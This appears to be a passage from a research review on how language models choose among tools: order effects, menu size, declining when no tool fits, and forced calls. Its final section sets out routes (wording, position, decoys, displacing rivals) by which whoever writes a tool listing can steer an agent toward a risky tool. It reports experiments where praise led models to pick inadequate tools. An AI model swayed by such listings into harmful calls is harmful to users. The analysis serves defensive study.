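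B still gets four calls for every three that C gets. With fixed scores, the shares of untouched tools on a single request can only rise or fall together, in proportion. If B had gained while C lost, the edit to A and D would have changed how the model compared B and C. Some of the researchers' other edits could also reveal such a change. When they scrambled the favourite's description in one group, another tool took nearly all of the favourite's calls. With fixed scores, that can happen only if the new favourite was already far ahead of the remaining tools.

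### When order matters less

Order matters most when nothing else favors one tool over the other. When Li and colleagues offered models pairs of tools that differed only in name, the models called the first tool in 92 to 100 percent of trials. Tools from different developers usually differ in several ways, so Li and colleagues also tested pairs of email tools that differed in server name, tool name, description and parameter name, using every combination and both orders. In the four models with precise estimates, being first multiplied a tool's odds of being chosen by 2 to 12. Having the ordinary parameter name `to` instead of `recipient_id` multiplied those odds by 16 to 90.

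The effect can vary in direction as well as size. When Wang gave GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini identical listings, each picked the first about 86 percent of the time. In exploratory trials with two neutral listings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first only 21 percent of the time. But the same Claude model always called the first tool in some of Li and colleagues' menus, so a model's preference for first or second place isn't fixed.

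For GPT-5.4-nano, Wang also reports how the gap between the two places depended on what the listings contained:

| Difference between the listings | First-place share minus second-place share, in points |
|---|---|
| None | +72 |
| Different wording, equally suitable, no praise | +47 |
| One tool doesn't cover the needed region or language | 0 |
| One tool has praise but too low a numeric limit | −71 |

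The first three rows fit a constant bonus for first place, which matters less as the tools become easier to tell apart, but the last row doesn't fit. If first place always adds the same positive amount to a tool's score, the gap can shrink to zero but can't reverse. A conditional logit with one coefficient per position, like the one Li and colleagues fitted, would therefore fail to fit these data. Wang made the comparison after seeing the results, and it covers only four applications, but a reversal of this size is hard to dismiss. Praise and the numeric limit may have opposite effects on nano's choice, with the last listing having more influence.

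When only one tool is right, order usually has little effect on capable models. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) tested 15 tools in five orders. Instruction-tuned models with at least 4 billion parameters called the right tool nearly 100 percent of the time wherever it appeared in the list, and showed no consistent preference for the beginning or end.

Weaker models did worse in an earlier test, *What Affects the Stability of Tool Learning?* (2024). Shuffling the tools cut a DeepSeek model's success rate from 41 to 27 percent on one set of tasks, while GPT-3.5's rate changed by only 3 points. But GPT-3.5 had a substantial order bias in *BiasBusters*, where any of the tools would have completed the task.

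Order may also matter more when the available tools aren't much help. In *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, shuffling an alphabetical list of tools hardly affected performance on tasks where tools are useful, but changed it considerably on the others. The researchers suggest that when there is no suitable tool to call, the order of the descriptions might lead the model to approach the task differently. They measured performance on whole tasks, so the results don't show which choices changed.

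### Taking order out of the choice

A developer can make choices repeatable by always sorting the list, but the sort order then influences the choice. Teng and colleagues found that sorting options from Z to A instead of A to Z changed 7 to 8 percent of answers without changing accuracy. Training on shuffled lists didn't fully remove the effect of order either, since one shuffle still changed about 6 percent of answers after three passes through the training data.

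Some model designs guarantee order invariance by giving every option the same position. When Teng and colleagues tested one of these designs, Set-LLM, reordering the options changed none of its answers. But adding an irrelevant option still shifted between 3 and 4 percentage points of probability among the original options, because the model could read all the options together. Removing order effects therefore doesn't by itself produce independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

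Prism-1, Teng and colleagues' own design, also prevents any option's text from affecting another option's score, so its design guarantees that it meets both requirements. Its accuracy with Gemma was 79.5 percent, compared with 80.4 percent for the same model trained to read an ordinary list. With Qwen, the figures were 78.0 and 77.9 percent. These tests had at most 20 options, so they don't rule out the larger losses that Rajput and colleagues found with separate scoring on much longer lists.

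Blankenstein and colleagues' remedy leaves the model unchanged but removes the final choice from it. A smaller model, Qwen3-14B, identifies the tools that can handle the request, and a program picks one at random. For GPT-4.1 mini, this reduced tool bias from 0.338 to 0.108 and order bias from 0.422 to 0.079. If the smaller model identified the suitable tools perfectly, they would all have the same strength, and Luce's axiom would hold exactly.

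They tested the filter on 1,000 requests with eight candidates each, of which between two and five were suitable. Of the tools it named, 99.6 percent were suitable, but it found only 88.6 percent of the suitable tools. Recall was lowest, at 77.2 percent, when two tools were suitable. The results imply that the filter named both on 54 percent of those requests and only one on the other 46 percent, leaving no random choice to make. If the filter tends to omit the same tool, that tool still loses calls. The filter is also a language model reading a list, so the order of the tools could affect which ones it omits.

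## How does accuracy change as the menu grows?

A language model usually becomes less accurate when its menu grows, but fixed scores predict such a loss, so it doesn't by itself violate IIA. Suppose that only one tool is right and that it is 1,000 times as strong as each distractor. With n distractors, Luce's formula gives

accuracy = 1,000 / (1,000 + n)

The model then calls the right tool 99 percent of the time against 10 distractors, 91 percent against 100 and 67 percent against 500.

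The rate of the loss is more informative. The odds of a right choice are 1,000 to n, so ten times as many distractors cut them to a tenth. In logarithms,

ln(right / wrong) = ln(1,000) − ln(n)

On a graph of the log-odds against ln(n), this relationship is a straight line with slope −1. Making the right tool stronger relative to each distractor raises the line without changing its slope. A researcher can therefore measure accuracy at several menu sizes and compare the slope with −1. This test is practical because it pools all the distractors. If the model called a particular distractor only once in a thousand runs, measuring the odds against that distractor alone would take a huge number of runs.

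### Other reasons for a different slope

The slope can differ from 1 even when every score is fixed. One reason is that some errors don't depend on the other tools. If the model gets the inputs wrong in 5 percent of runs regardless of the menu, its accuracy in the example is 94 percent with 10 distractors and 86 percent with 100. The odds of success fall by a factor of 2.5 instead of 10, so the line looks too flat.

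Pooling easy and hard requests also flattens the line. Suppose the right tool is 10,000 times as strong as each distractor on half the requests and only 10 times as strong on the other half. Average accuracy falls from 75 percent with 10 distractors to 54 percent with 100, so the odds of a correct choice again fall by a factor of about 2.5.

The line can also be too steep if a few of the added tools compete much more strongly than the rest. Suppose each added tool has a 1 percent chance of being one that the model always calls instead of the right tool, and the others have no effect. Average accuracy with n added tools is then 0.99ⁿ, which is 61 percent for 50 added tools and 37 percent for 100. Going from 50 to 100 divides the odds of a correct call by 2.7 instead of 2. A steep slope is therefore evidence against fixed scores only if the added tools are about equally strong.

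### A steep fall in libraries of skills

Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, found that accuracy fell much more steeply than fixed scores with equal distractors would predict. Li gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, libraries of up to 200 skills, each with a name, a short description and instructions. The model had to name the skill that fitted a task. Both models were right more than 90 percent of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20 percent with 200.

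If all distractors are equally strong, an accuracy of about 95 percent with 20 skills means the right skill is about 361 times as strong as each distractor, since its odds against all 19 together are 19 to 1. With 199 distractors, accuracy should then be 361/560, or about 64 percent, which is about three times what Li found.

Li fits the results with this curve:

accuracy = α / (1 + (N/κ)^γ)

Here N is the number of skills, α is the accuracy in a small library, κ is the library size at which accuracy has halved, and γ sets how steeply accuracy falls. If α and γ are both 1, this is essentially the fixed-score formula, with κ as the strength of the right skill. Li estimates that κ is 91.8 and γ is 1.72 for GPT-4o-mini, and that κ is 83.5 and γ is 1.56 for GPT-4o. Doubling a large library therefore divides the odds of a right choice by about three.

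Accuracy can halve as the menu grows even when scores are fixed. In the earlier example, it reaches 50 percent at 1,000 distractors. A halving point therefore isn't evidence of limited capacity, though Li compares κ to the limits of human working memory. Only the steepness of the fall, which Li describes as a phase transition, needs another explanation.

Most of the fall in accuracy could come from similar skills accumulating as the library grows. Li's full pool contains 40 categories of skill with five templates each, so a library of 200 includes all five templates from every category. A model that always found the right category but couldn't tell its templates apart would be right 20 percent of the time with 200 skills. Smaller random libraries contain fewer of the similar templates, so the same model would be right about 39 percent of the time with 100 skills and 61 percent with 50. Li's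 fitted curves give about 20 percent with 200 skills, 43 percent with 100 and 70 percent with 50. The match isn't exact, since the models Li tested do better than this guessing in the smaller libraries.

Li also thinks similar skills probably cause the fall in accuracy. Li says each query clearly points to one skill, so a careful reader should be able to tell the templates apart. Either the models couldn't do this, or some queries were less specific than Li intended.

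In a separate experiment, Li tested similarity more directly by giving skills such as `calculate_sum` competitors with similar descriptions but different functions, such as `compute_average`. With 20 distinct skills and no competitors, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were always right. When the 20 were instead ten skills with one competitor each, accuracy was 18 to 30 percentage points lower. With two competitors for each of the ten skills, GPT-4o was right 70 percent of the time and GPT-4o-mini 37 percent, barely better than picking at random from each group of three.

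As in *Mem2ActBench*, fixed scores can explain the harm from similar competitors, but GPT-4o-mini's results suggest a further check. It made errors on at most 30 percent of tasks with one competitor per skill and on 63 percent with two. Li set the models to give the same answer each time, so contraction consistency should apply. If it does, and the larger libraries keep the original competitors, the new competitors alone would have to mislead the model on at least 33 percent of tasks. Running the model with the new competitors in place of the original ones would test this.

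Prompt length seems to have affected accuracy much less than the number and similarity of the skills did, at least up to about 45,000 tokens of instructions. In another experiment, Li put each skill's instructions in the prompt and varied their length from about 30 to 300 tokens, or from about 4,500 to 45,000 in total for a library of 150 skills. For both models, the accuracy curves for the different lengths largely overlapped.

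### Hundreds of random tools

*LongFuncEval* (Kate, Pedapati and colleagues, 2025) used much longer prompts and placed the right tool among random tools from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. The menus ranged from 8,192 to 120,000 tokens and held between 49 and 741 tools on average. The test also varied the right tool's position, from a tenth of the way down the list to nine tenths.

The table covers only the benchmark's "simple" requests. A call counts as correct only if both the tool and its inputs are right. The last column compares the odds of a correct call in the second column with those in the third.

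| Model | Highest accuracy at any size (%) | 741 tools, best position (%) | 741 tools, worst position (%) | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94 | 83 | 74 | 3.2 |
| ToolACE-8B | 92 | 71 | 28 | 4.7 |
| BitAgent-8B | 92 | 57 | 12 | 8.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 91 | 45 | 14 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 92 | 40 | 2 | 17 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 81 | 18 | 8 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93 | 32 | 19 | 28 |
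| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | 17 | 9 | 30 |

Going from 49 tools to 741 multiplies the number of distractors by about 15, so if scores are fixed, the odds of success should fall by the same factor. The odds fell by less than this for four models and by more for four others. But these figures also include errors other than choosing the wrong tool. Some of GPT-4o's errors, for example, are wrong inputs, which may occur at any menu size and could make its line look too flat.

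The steeper losses may come from the length of the prompt. Kate and colleagues found that the models that did badly on long menus often failed to produce a call in a valid format. Mistral Large fell from 94 percent to zero. When asked for the area of a triangle, it worked out the answer in prose instead of calling the tool. On another request, it output the name `prime_factors` instead of `get_prime_factors`. Adding competing tools wouldn't cause errors like these. A cleaner slope test would use only the runs in which the model called a tool on the menu, and compare the number of calls to the right tool with the number to wrong ones.

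Accuracy in these long lists also depends heavily on where the right tool appears. BitAgent-8B's accuracy ranged from 12 to 57 percent across positions in lists of the same length. A study that always put the right tool in the same place could therefore find a very different effect of menu length depending on the place it chose. With the two longest menus, ToolACE-8B, BitAgent-8B and Llama 3.1 70B tended to do better when the right tool came late in the list, while Granite did worst when it was in the middle.

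GPT-4o was an exception on a second subset of requests, called "live simple". When the right tool was a tenth of the way down the list, its accuracy rose as distractors were added to the menu (the reported loss of accuracy is about −21 percent). If GPT-4o chose the right tool more often, this violates regularity. But it may have chosen equally well and made fewer mistakes with tool inputs, and the accuracy figures don't show which happened.

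### Thousands of tools

*RAG-MCP* (Gan and Sun, 2025) covers the widest range of menu sizes. They gave a model 20 web-search tasks and between 1 and 11,100 MCP servers, only one of which was suitable. They report success above 90 percent at positions below 30, mixed results from 31 to 70, and mostly failures beyond about 100.

These results are roughly what fixed scores predict. If a model is right 90 percent of the time with 30 servers, the suitable server's score is about 260 times each distractor's. The model should then choose correctly about 72 percent of the time with 100 servers, 21 percent with 1,000 and 2 percent with 11,100. The results are too coarse to show whether the real slope is 1 or 1.5.

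It is also unclear what the test measured. Gan and Sun describe the same scale as both the number of servers and the position of the right one. They drew the distractors from a registry of "over 4,400" servers, so the longest menus must have contained repeats unless the registry was far larger than that. They attribute the failures to worse retrieval, although the design they describe gives the model the whole list.

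Gan and Sun's second experiment makes the curve harder to trust. When the model saw all the available descriptions, it chose the right server in only 13.62 percent of trials, far below the success rate above 90 percent that they report for fewer than 30 servers. Yet the prompts averaged 2,134 tokens, enough for only about ten tools if each description takes roughly 200 tokens, the figure Repantis and colleagues use. *RAG-MCP* is therefore weak evidence for any particular limit on the number of tools.

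### A few similar tools can do as much harm as hundreds of random ones

Repantis and colleagues also used functions from the Berkeley leaderboard, but they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the five that best matched each request. When an embedding retriever selected the five and the right tool was among them, Claude picked it 84.6 percent of the time. GPT-4o made a fully correct call 74 to 83 percent of the time with about 740 random distractors, so it must have chosen the right tool at least that often.

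If each tool's score is fixed, Claude Sonnet 4.6's result implies that the right tool was about 22 times as strong as each of the four similar tools, while GPT-4o's results imply that it was at least 2,100 to 3,600 times as strong as each random tool. By this rough estimate, models wrongly call a similar tool about 100 times as often as a random one. Claude is much newer than GPT-4o, so a difference in ability is unlikely to explain the gap.

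Some of Claude's errors may be choices between equivalent tools, as with the BM25 lists. When the embedding retriever ranked the right tool second to fifth, Claude picked it from the list of five only 50.0 percent of the time.

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor's *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling* (2025) also reports that function calling gets worse when semantically similar tools are added to the menu, according to Repantis and colleagues. Microsoft Research uses the term *tool-space interference* for tools making each other less effective.

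### When the library grows but the menu doesn't

A larger library can reduce accuracy even if the menu shown to the model gets no longer. Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Tools*, call this the "Tool Overload Phenomenon". They studied agents that solve scientific problems by writing small functions, which they save for later use. They compared libraries of 100, 250 and 500 functions on questions in chemistry, mathematics, physics and materials science, using GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B.

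The retriever searched with either the whole question or smaller sub-questions. Comparing the smallest library with the largest for each model, subject and search method gives 24 comparisons. Accuracy was lower with the largest library, which had 500 functions, in 18 of them, and the average change across all 24 was a loss of 2.1 points. Qwen's accuracy on materials science fell the most, from 35.8 to 24.0 percent, when the retriever searched with the whole question. But GPT-3.5-turbo gained 5 points in mathematics with the same search method.

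Lu and colleagues partly blame "choice paralysis" in the language model. But the model can't be reacting to a longer menu, because the retriever gives it only the three best matches for each step. A larger library can keep the useful function out of those three, as in the refund example, or lead the retriever to return three functions that are hard to tell apart. The experiment doesn't separate these causes.

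### Separating number, similarity and length

Adding real tools to a menu usually gives the model more options to consider and lengthens the prompt, and some of the added tools may resemble the right one. To separate the effects of menu size, prompt length and similarity, a researcher has to change one and hold the other two constant.

| What to change | What to hold constant | What a fall in accuracy would show |
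|---|---|---|
| Replace filler text with unrelated tools | Prompt length, kind of distractor | Harm from more competitors |
| Replace unrelated distractors with similar ones of equal length | Number of tools, prompt length | Harm from similarity |
| Add filler text | The tools and their order | Harm from a longer prompt |

Li comes close to the second and third designs, but with skills instead of tools, and finds a large effect of similarity and no clear effect of length. *LongFuncEval* doesn't separate the number of tools from prompt length, because adding tools also lengthens the prompt. Its random distractors keep similarity low on average, though a random draw from a large pool will sometimes include a close match.

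To run the slope test, a researcher should use one request and the same mix of distractors at every menu size. If one tool in ten is similar to the right tool in the small menu, one in ten should be similar in the large menu. The right tool should appear equally often at the same relative positions, and the researcher should average the log-odds across positions, not the shares. The researcher should also add filler text to make the prompts equally long, because differences in length could otherwise change the slope.

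Estimating the slope from small menus takes many runs, because a model that is right 99 percent of the time makes only about 4 errors in 400 runs. If the right tool is 1,000 times as strong as each distractor, comparing menus with 100 and 1,000 distractors takes fewer runs. About 1,100 runs with 100 distractors would give some 100 errors, and 400 runs with 1,000 distractors would give some 200. The standard error of the slope would be about 0.06, small enough to distinguish a slope of 1 from the slopes of more than 1.5 that Li found.

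The published curves also need updating. The models in *LongFuncEval*, *RAG-MCP* and Li's study all date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may cope better with long lists. In Kher and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 completed as many tasks when it was shown the whole of the largest registry as when it was shown a shortlist of 30 tools. But a newer model with a higher line on the graph could still have a slope of 1, in which case its accuracy would fall in the same way, only at larger menu sizes.

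## Does the model decline when no tool fits?

Tests of accuracy on long menus always include one right tool among the choices. When no tool fits, the model should choose the no-call option, which means answering directly, asking a question or explaining that it can't help.

Luce's model assigns a strength to the no-call option, as it does to each tool. If that option is 20 times as strong as each unsuitable tool, a language model offered n such tools declines with probability 20 / (20 + n). A two-stage model that first judges whether any tool fits would decline equally often however long the list is, as long as its judgement stays equally good.

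Not every two-stage model predicts this. Under Manzini and Mariotti's rule, a model declines only if it shortlists no tool, so every added tool is another chance to shortlist an unsuitable one. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each kind of model declines, assuming that each declines in 20 out of 21 runs when the only tool offered is unsuitable.

| Unsuitable tools | Fixed scores | Each tool may slip onto the shortlist | One judgement of the whole list |
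|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| 20 | 50 | 38 | 95 |
| 100 | 17 | 1 | 95 |

With 20 tools, 100 runs are enough to distinguish a rate of 50 percent from one of 95 percent. Accuracy is a much less sensitive test. Under fixed scores, if the menu also held a right tool that scored 1,000 times as high as each unsuitable one, going from one unsuitable tool to 20 would lower the right tool's share of choices by only 2 points. The no-call option also has no position in the list, so adding tools can't move it.

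A flat line could also occur if the 20 tools are near-duplicates. The model may then mostly choose one in place of another, so that all 20 together reduce the no-call rate no more than one of them would. The test therefore needs tools that differ from one another.

### Tests in which nothing fits

The best-known test of whether a model declines when no tool fits is in the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which measures the ability to abstain among other things (Patil, Mao and colleagues, *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, 2025). EvalScope's *bfcl v4*, a guide to running the benchmark, lists 240 "irrelevance" items and another 884 in the "live" set, which comes from users. A model passes if it makes no call, whether or not it gives a reason (*Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*, 2025). In one item, which *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) reproduces,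 the user asks for the area of a triangle with a base of 10 metres and a height of 5, and the only function calculates body mass index. The model can pass by working out the area itself.

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) reports average irrelevance scores of 80.2 percent for leading models and 62.5 percent for open ones. The leading models include GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, so newer models may do better. Jev, the classifier whose odds shifted whenever Rajput and colleagues added an option, does much worse. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (Wu and Lim, 2026) found that Jev chose the right function for 98.4 percent of Berkeley items but was right about whether to call any function for only 52.0 percent. A high score for choosing among tools therefore doesn't mean that a model decides well whether to use one.

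*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) made the mismatches harder to spot. It took live questions from the Berkeley benchmark and used a language model to rewrite some so that the tools were on the right subject but couldn't answer them. In a typical case, the user wants grades but the tool offered is for student records. Of the 3,652 questions, 1,295 need a tool call, 1,062 lack a detail that the model should ask for, and 1,295 have no suitable tool. All of them depend on real-time data, a database or some other tool, so answering directly is always wrong.

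The two benchmarks can rank models differently. On When2Call, GPT-4-Turbo scored 64.3 percent and GPT-4o scored 61.3 percent, a gap that could be due to chance with 300 questions. On the Berkeley irrelevance items, GPT-4-Turbo scored 35.6 percent and GPT-4o scored 83.8 percent.

More recently, *To Call or Not to Call* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on When2Call. It reports a headline "no-call accuracy" of 2 to 42 percent, but its overall scores add up only if that figure covers the 1,062 questions with a missing detail and leaves out those with no suitable tool.

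The models' response counts still put an upper limit on how often they declined when no tool fit. Qwen3.5-4B said it couldn't help 466 times in the whole test, so it can have given that reply to at most 36 percent of the 1,295 questions that called for it. Across the six models, this limit ranges from 13 to 42 percent. All six also made more tool calls than the 1,295 that the questions required, from 1,993 for Ministral 3 8B to 3,318 for Gemma 3 1B.

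MetaTool, the benchmark that Repantis and colleagues used to compare retrievers, tests two abilities separately. *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger* (2025) describes a set of 1,040 queries that test whether a model recognises when it needs a tool. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) describes another part of the benchmark, which tests whether a model can indicate that no suitable tool is available. A model could do well on the first and badly on the second. For example, it could recognise that a request for live share prices needs a tool but fail to indicate that the menu has none for it.

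*AgentAbstain* (2026), a newer benchmark for agents, sets a stricter standard. One of its categories covers tasks that the available tools can't achieve in any order or with any inputs. The agent has to acknowledge the gap, and finishing the task by a workaround doesn't count as abstaining. A model that doesn't mention the missing tool could therefore pass the Berkeley test and fail this one. A study of choice would do best to record answering, asking and admitting inability as separate options, since a change in the menu can move a model from one to another. Paturi and colleagues found such a shift when the presence of a useless tool stopped Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from answering easy questions, mostly without the model calling any tool.

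### Similar tools and longer lists

False calls tend to go to tools that resemble the request. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) examined all the errors (17, 11 and 6) that three fine-tuned models made on the 240 Berkeley irrelevance items. In every case, the name or inputs of the called tool overlapped with the request. For example, one model called `lawsuit_search` when asked about traffic laws in Texas. The analysis doesn't give the share of all 240 items that have such an overlap, and the triangle item has one too, since both the request and the function mention height. The errors therefore suggest that similarity matters but don't show how much. Fixed scores could explain such an effect, as they can for accuracy.

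There seems to be no published experiment that lengthens a list of unsuitable tools while keeping the request the same, so the prediction in the table is untested. Three studies have similar designs.

*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) compared an empty menu with a menu of one unsuitable tool, using 296 requests for each. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-8B invented a tool in 4.1 percent of responses to the empty menu. With one unsuitable tool available, it misused that tool or invented another in 36.2 percent. But the requests also differed, because the user named the missing tool when the menu was empty and only described the task when the menu had an unsuitable tool.

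When2Call has 258 questions with no tools, 712 with one and 2,682 with two or more. Ross and colleagues expected questions with several tools to be harder, since the model has to check whether any of them fits. Their main results don't separate the three groups. Even if they did, the comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of the number of tools, because the questions also differ between groups.

Wu and Lim varied the length of the list but always included a right action. Going from 10 possible actions to 50 lowered Jev's accuracy by 6.7 percentage points. Of the 208 errors, 192 were on decisions about whether the agent had enough authorization or information to act, and none were on ordinary tool selection. By a rough calculation from their averages, the odds of a right decision fell by a factor of 1.8. If each action had a fixed score and the alternatives were equally strong, the odds would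 have fallen by a factor of 5.4. The smaller fall looks more like the result of a separate judgement of whether to act. However, 39 of the 60 kinds of scenario were too easy to show any effect, which could make the average fall look too small.

A direct test would need only 4,000 calls. A researcher could take 50 irrelevance items and add functions from other items, after checking that none can serve the request. The model would then see each item with lists of 1, 5, 20 and 100 functions, 20 times per list length, in prompts of equal length.

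### Calling too often and too rarely

A model can also decline when a tool does fit. If the no-call option has the same strength whether or not a tool fits, changing that strength reduces one error but increases the other. Suppose the right tool has a strength of 1,000, each unsuitable tool 1 and the no-call option 20. With 20 unsuitable tools, the model declines in 50 percent of runs. If the right tool replaces one of them, the model calls it in 96 percent. Making the no-call option ten times as strong raises correct declines to 91 percent but lowers correct calls to 82 percent. To improve both, training has to widen the gap in strength between right and unsuitable tools.

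Instructions mostly seem to change how readily a model calls any tool. Shi and colleagues added an instruction to ask before acting when a request lacks necessary details. Ministral 3 8B then asked in 87.1 percent of the cases where it should have, up from 41.7 percent, but called a tool in only 35.9 percent of the cases where it should have, down from 92.0 percent. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) likewise found that prompts discouraging tool use reduced calls on hard tasks that need tools as well as on easy ones. Paturi and colleagues' sentence about scope raised the rate of answers to easy questions by up to 45.6 percentage points, but it also stopped the model from making some calls it needed to make.

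Shi and colleagues got a better trade-off between no-call accuracy and call accuracy by changing the model's internal activity than by using the cautionary sentence. They identified features in each model's activations that predict, just before the first word of the response, whether the model will make a call or ask for information. Shifting those features against calling raised Qwen3.5-9B's no-call accuracy by 17.0 points and lowered its call accuracy by 4.7. The cautionary sentence raised no-call accuracy by 41.8 points and lowered call accuracy by 28.7. Because the signal appears before the model names a tool, it could come from a separate first stage that decides whether to call, or from a single comparison of all the options.

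Training can make a model too likely to call a tool or too likely to decline. *Hammer* (2024) found that fine-tuning a small model on function calls made it better at calling functions but worse at detecting when none fits. To correct this, it added 7,500 training examples with the right function removed. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that public training data contained refusals such as "I don't have access to tools that...", and that a model trained on this data scored higher on irrelevance detection partly because it had become less likely to call any tool.

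Researchers disagree about whether training can avoid this trade-off. Yin and colleagues conclude that it can't. They trained a model to prefer honest refusals when the necessary tool was missing and correct calls when it was available. Its rate of false calls with one unsuitable tool fell from 100 to 71.4 percent, but its reward on ordinary tool tasks also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34.

Ross and colleagues got a better result. The table compares two small models after ordinary training on tool calls, after the same training with When2Call examples added, and after preference training, which rewards good responses over bad ones. Both columns show percentages on the live Berkeley items.

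| Model and training | Declines when nothing fits | Correct call when a tool fits |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, ordinary | 41.1 | 57.9 |
| 4B, examples added | 67.5 | 51.7 |
| 4B, preference training | 77.4 | 54.0 |
| 8B, ordinary | 36.3 | 62.2 |
| 8B, examples added | 61.0 | 57.5 |
| 8B, preference training | 78.1 | 62.5 |

The larger model declined more than twice as often when it should have, with no drop in correct calls, so the trade-off can be avoided. This may be because half of the preference examples compared a correct call with a flawed one, such as a call with a wrong input. Those examples teach a model to make better calls, while examples that compare a call with a refusal mainly teach it when to call. But the two studies started from different models, and Yin and colleagues' model had the harder starting point because it made false calls in every response.

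Training a model to reason before it calls a tool may make it less likely to decline when no tool fits. Yin and colleagues measured how often a model called a tool when given one unsuitable tool. The rate was 54.7 percent before reinforcement learning on tool tasks, 63.6 percent after training to call tools directly, and 100 percent after training to reason first. The version that reasoned also learned the tasks much better, so part of the difference may be due to how thoroughly each version had learned to call tools.

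### When the developer requires a call

When a developer forces the model to call a tool and none fits, every run ends in an error. If a tool fits but the user has left out a detail, the model has to guess the detail because it can't ask.

With fixed scores, forcing a call shouldn't change the odds between tools. In the example with 20 unsuitable tools, each gets 2.5 percent of free choices and 5 percent of forced ones. If the model first judges whether anything fits, the odds may change, because forced choices include runs in which it would have rejected the whole list, and it may compare the tools differently in those runs. Comparing forced choices with the free runs that end in a call would therefore also test IIA, but only for models that reason as usual before a forced call, which Claude does not.

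A developer who needs a call on every turn can restore the option to decline by listing a tool named `no_suitable_tool`. This tool has a position and a description, so order and wording can affect how often the model picks it. Adding it when the model can also make no call could reduce over-calling. If scores are fixed and the added tool has the same score as making no call, the rate of declining with 20 unsuitable tools should rise from 50 to 67 percent. If the model treats the two ways of declining as one option, the rate will stay at 50 percent.

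## Can the menu be used to steer an agent towards a risky tool?

Anyone who adds a tool, or writes its description, controls part of the menu and can therefore influence what the model calls. The stakes are highest when a tool is risky, meaning that a call to it can do harm, such as deleting files, leaking private data or misusing administrator access. Each menu effect offers a way to win calls for such a tool:

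| Route | What someone changes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The tool's own name or description | Many experiments, including one with harmful tools |
| Position | The tool's place in the list | Large effects between equivalent tools, but no demonstrated attack in the studies below |
| Neighbours | Other tools on the menu, including decoys that the model never calls | Theory, and one classifier's choices |
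| Displacement | Extra tools that push rivals off a retriever's shortlist | Experiments with small models |

### Praise against checkable claims

Wang's *Advertising to Agents*, the most careful test of wording, studies ordinary sales language. Wang gave GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini one request and two tools, and the model had to call exactly one of the tools. In the main comparison, the tools did the same job, but one description could include praise with no checkable content ("A world-class weather forecast tool") or a specification, such as the resolution of the forecast grid. Wang used neutral filler to even out the lengths of the descriptions and presented every pair in both orders.

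Wang fixed the hypotheses, descriptions and analysis before the main runs, in a dated entry in the project's own repository. Wang locked the analysis on 11 applications, then ran three held-out applications once. The praise results for mini cover only three of the 11 applications, for budget reasons. All the results are provisional, because two raters still have to check that the praise contains no verifiable claims.

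The table gives the change in the tool's share of calls, in percentage points.

| Added to the description | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Superlatives | +31 | +39 |
| Claims of popularity | +18 | +16 |
| Endorsement by authorities | +7 | +24 |
| Promises of good outcomes | +6 | +4 |
| All four kinds of praise | +44 | +43 |
| Checkable specification | +28 | +40 |

A specification increased a tool's share about as much as a single superlative did. This isn't necessarily poor judgement, since a forecast's grid resolution may not matter to someone who wants tomorrow's temperature. But a provider gains about as much from an empty phrase as from an informative one, and the model can't check a specification before it calls the tool. In exploratory trials with four models, adding invented statistics and endorsements to praise lowered the tool's share by only 2 points.

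On the held-out applications, combining all four kinds of praise still raised the share by 35 points for nano and 31 for mini. No single kind had a significant effect there, so the preregistered hypothesis about single kinds failed. This result is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the tests could reliably detect only effects of at least 16 to 26 points.

Praise also mattered more when the praised tool came second. For nano, it multiplied the odds of a call by about 5 when the tool came first and by about 130 when it came second. If praise and first place each added a fixed amount to a tool's score, praise would multiply the odds equally in both positions, although pooling different applications could explain some of the gap.

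### Picks of tools that could not do the job

Wang also praised tools that couldn't complete the task. When the tool lacked the necessary region or language, neither model ever picked it, with or without praise. The results were different when the tool fell short on a numeric limit. The next table gives the percentage of trials in which each model picked the inadequate tool, without praise and with all four kinds.

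| Task | Inadequate tool's limit | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle a 300 MB file | 5 MB | 50 → 80 | – |
| Find 15 sources | 5 results | 8 → 68 | 0 → 43 |
| Run code for 5 minutes | 10 seconds | 8 → 50 | 0 → 0 |
| Invite 40 people | 5 people | 5 → 35 | 0 → 0 |
| Email 120 people | 3 people | 0 → 20 | – |
| Analyse 250,000 rows | 1,000 rows | 3 → 13 | 0 → 0 |

In the file task, nano scored 50 percent without praise, as a model would if it ignored the limits. The alternative's limit there was 2 GB, so the model had to compare different units. In the search task, the shortfall was small. Praise thus seems to do the most damage when the model hasn't worked out which tool is adequate, as we would expect if menu effects are mistakes. However, Wang separated numeric limits from the others only after seeing the results. Praise also made these descriptions longer, and the added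 length may account for part of the effect.

Praise had a much weaker effect in the test closest to a risky tool, where the praised tool required access to personal data that the task didn't need. It raised nano's picks of that tool by 3 points and didn't raise mini's. But Wang points out that the models were told in the request that no personal data was necessary, so a user who doesn't mention privacy might get less protection.

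### Published attacks

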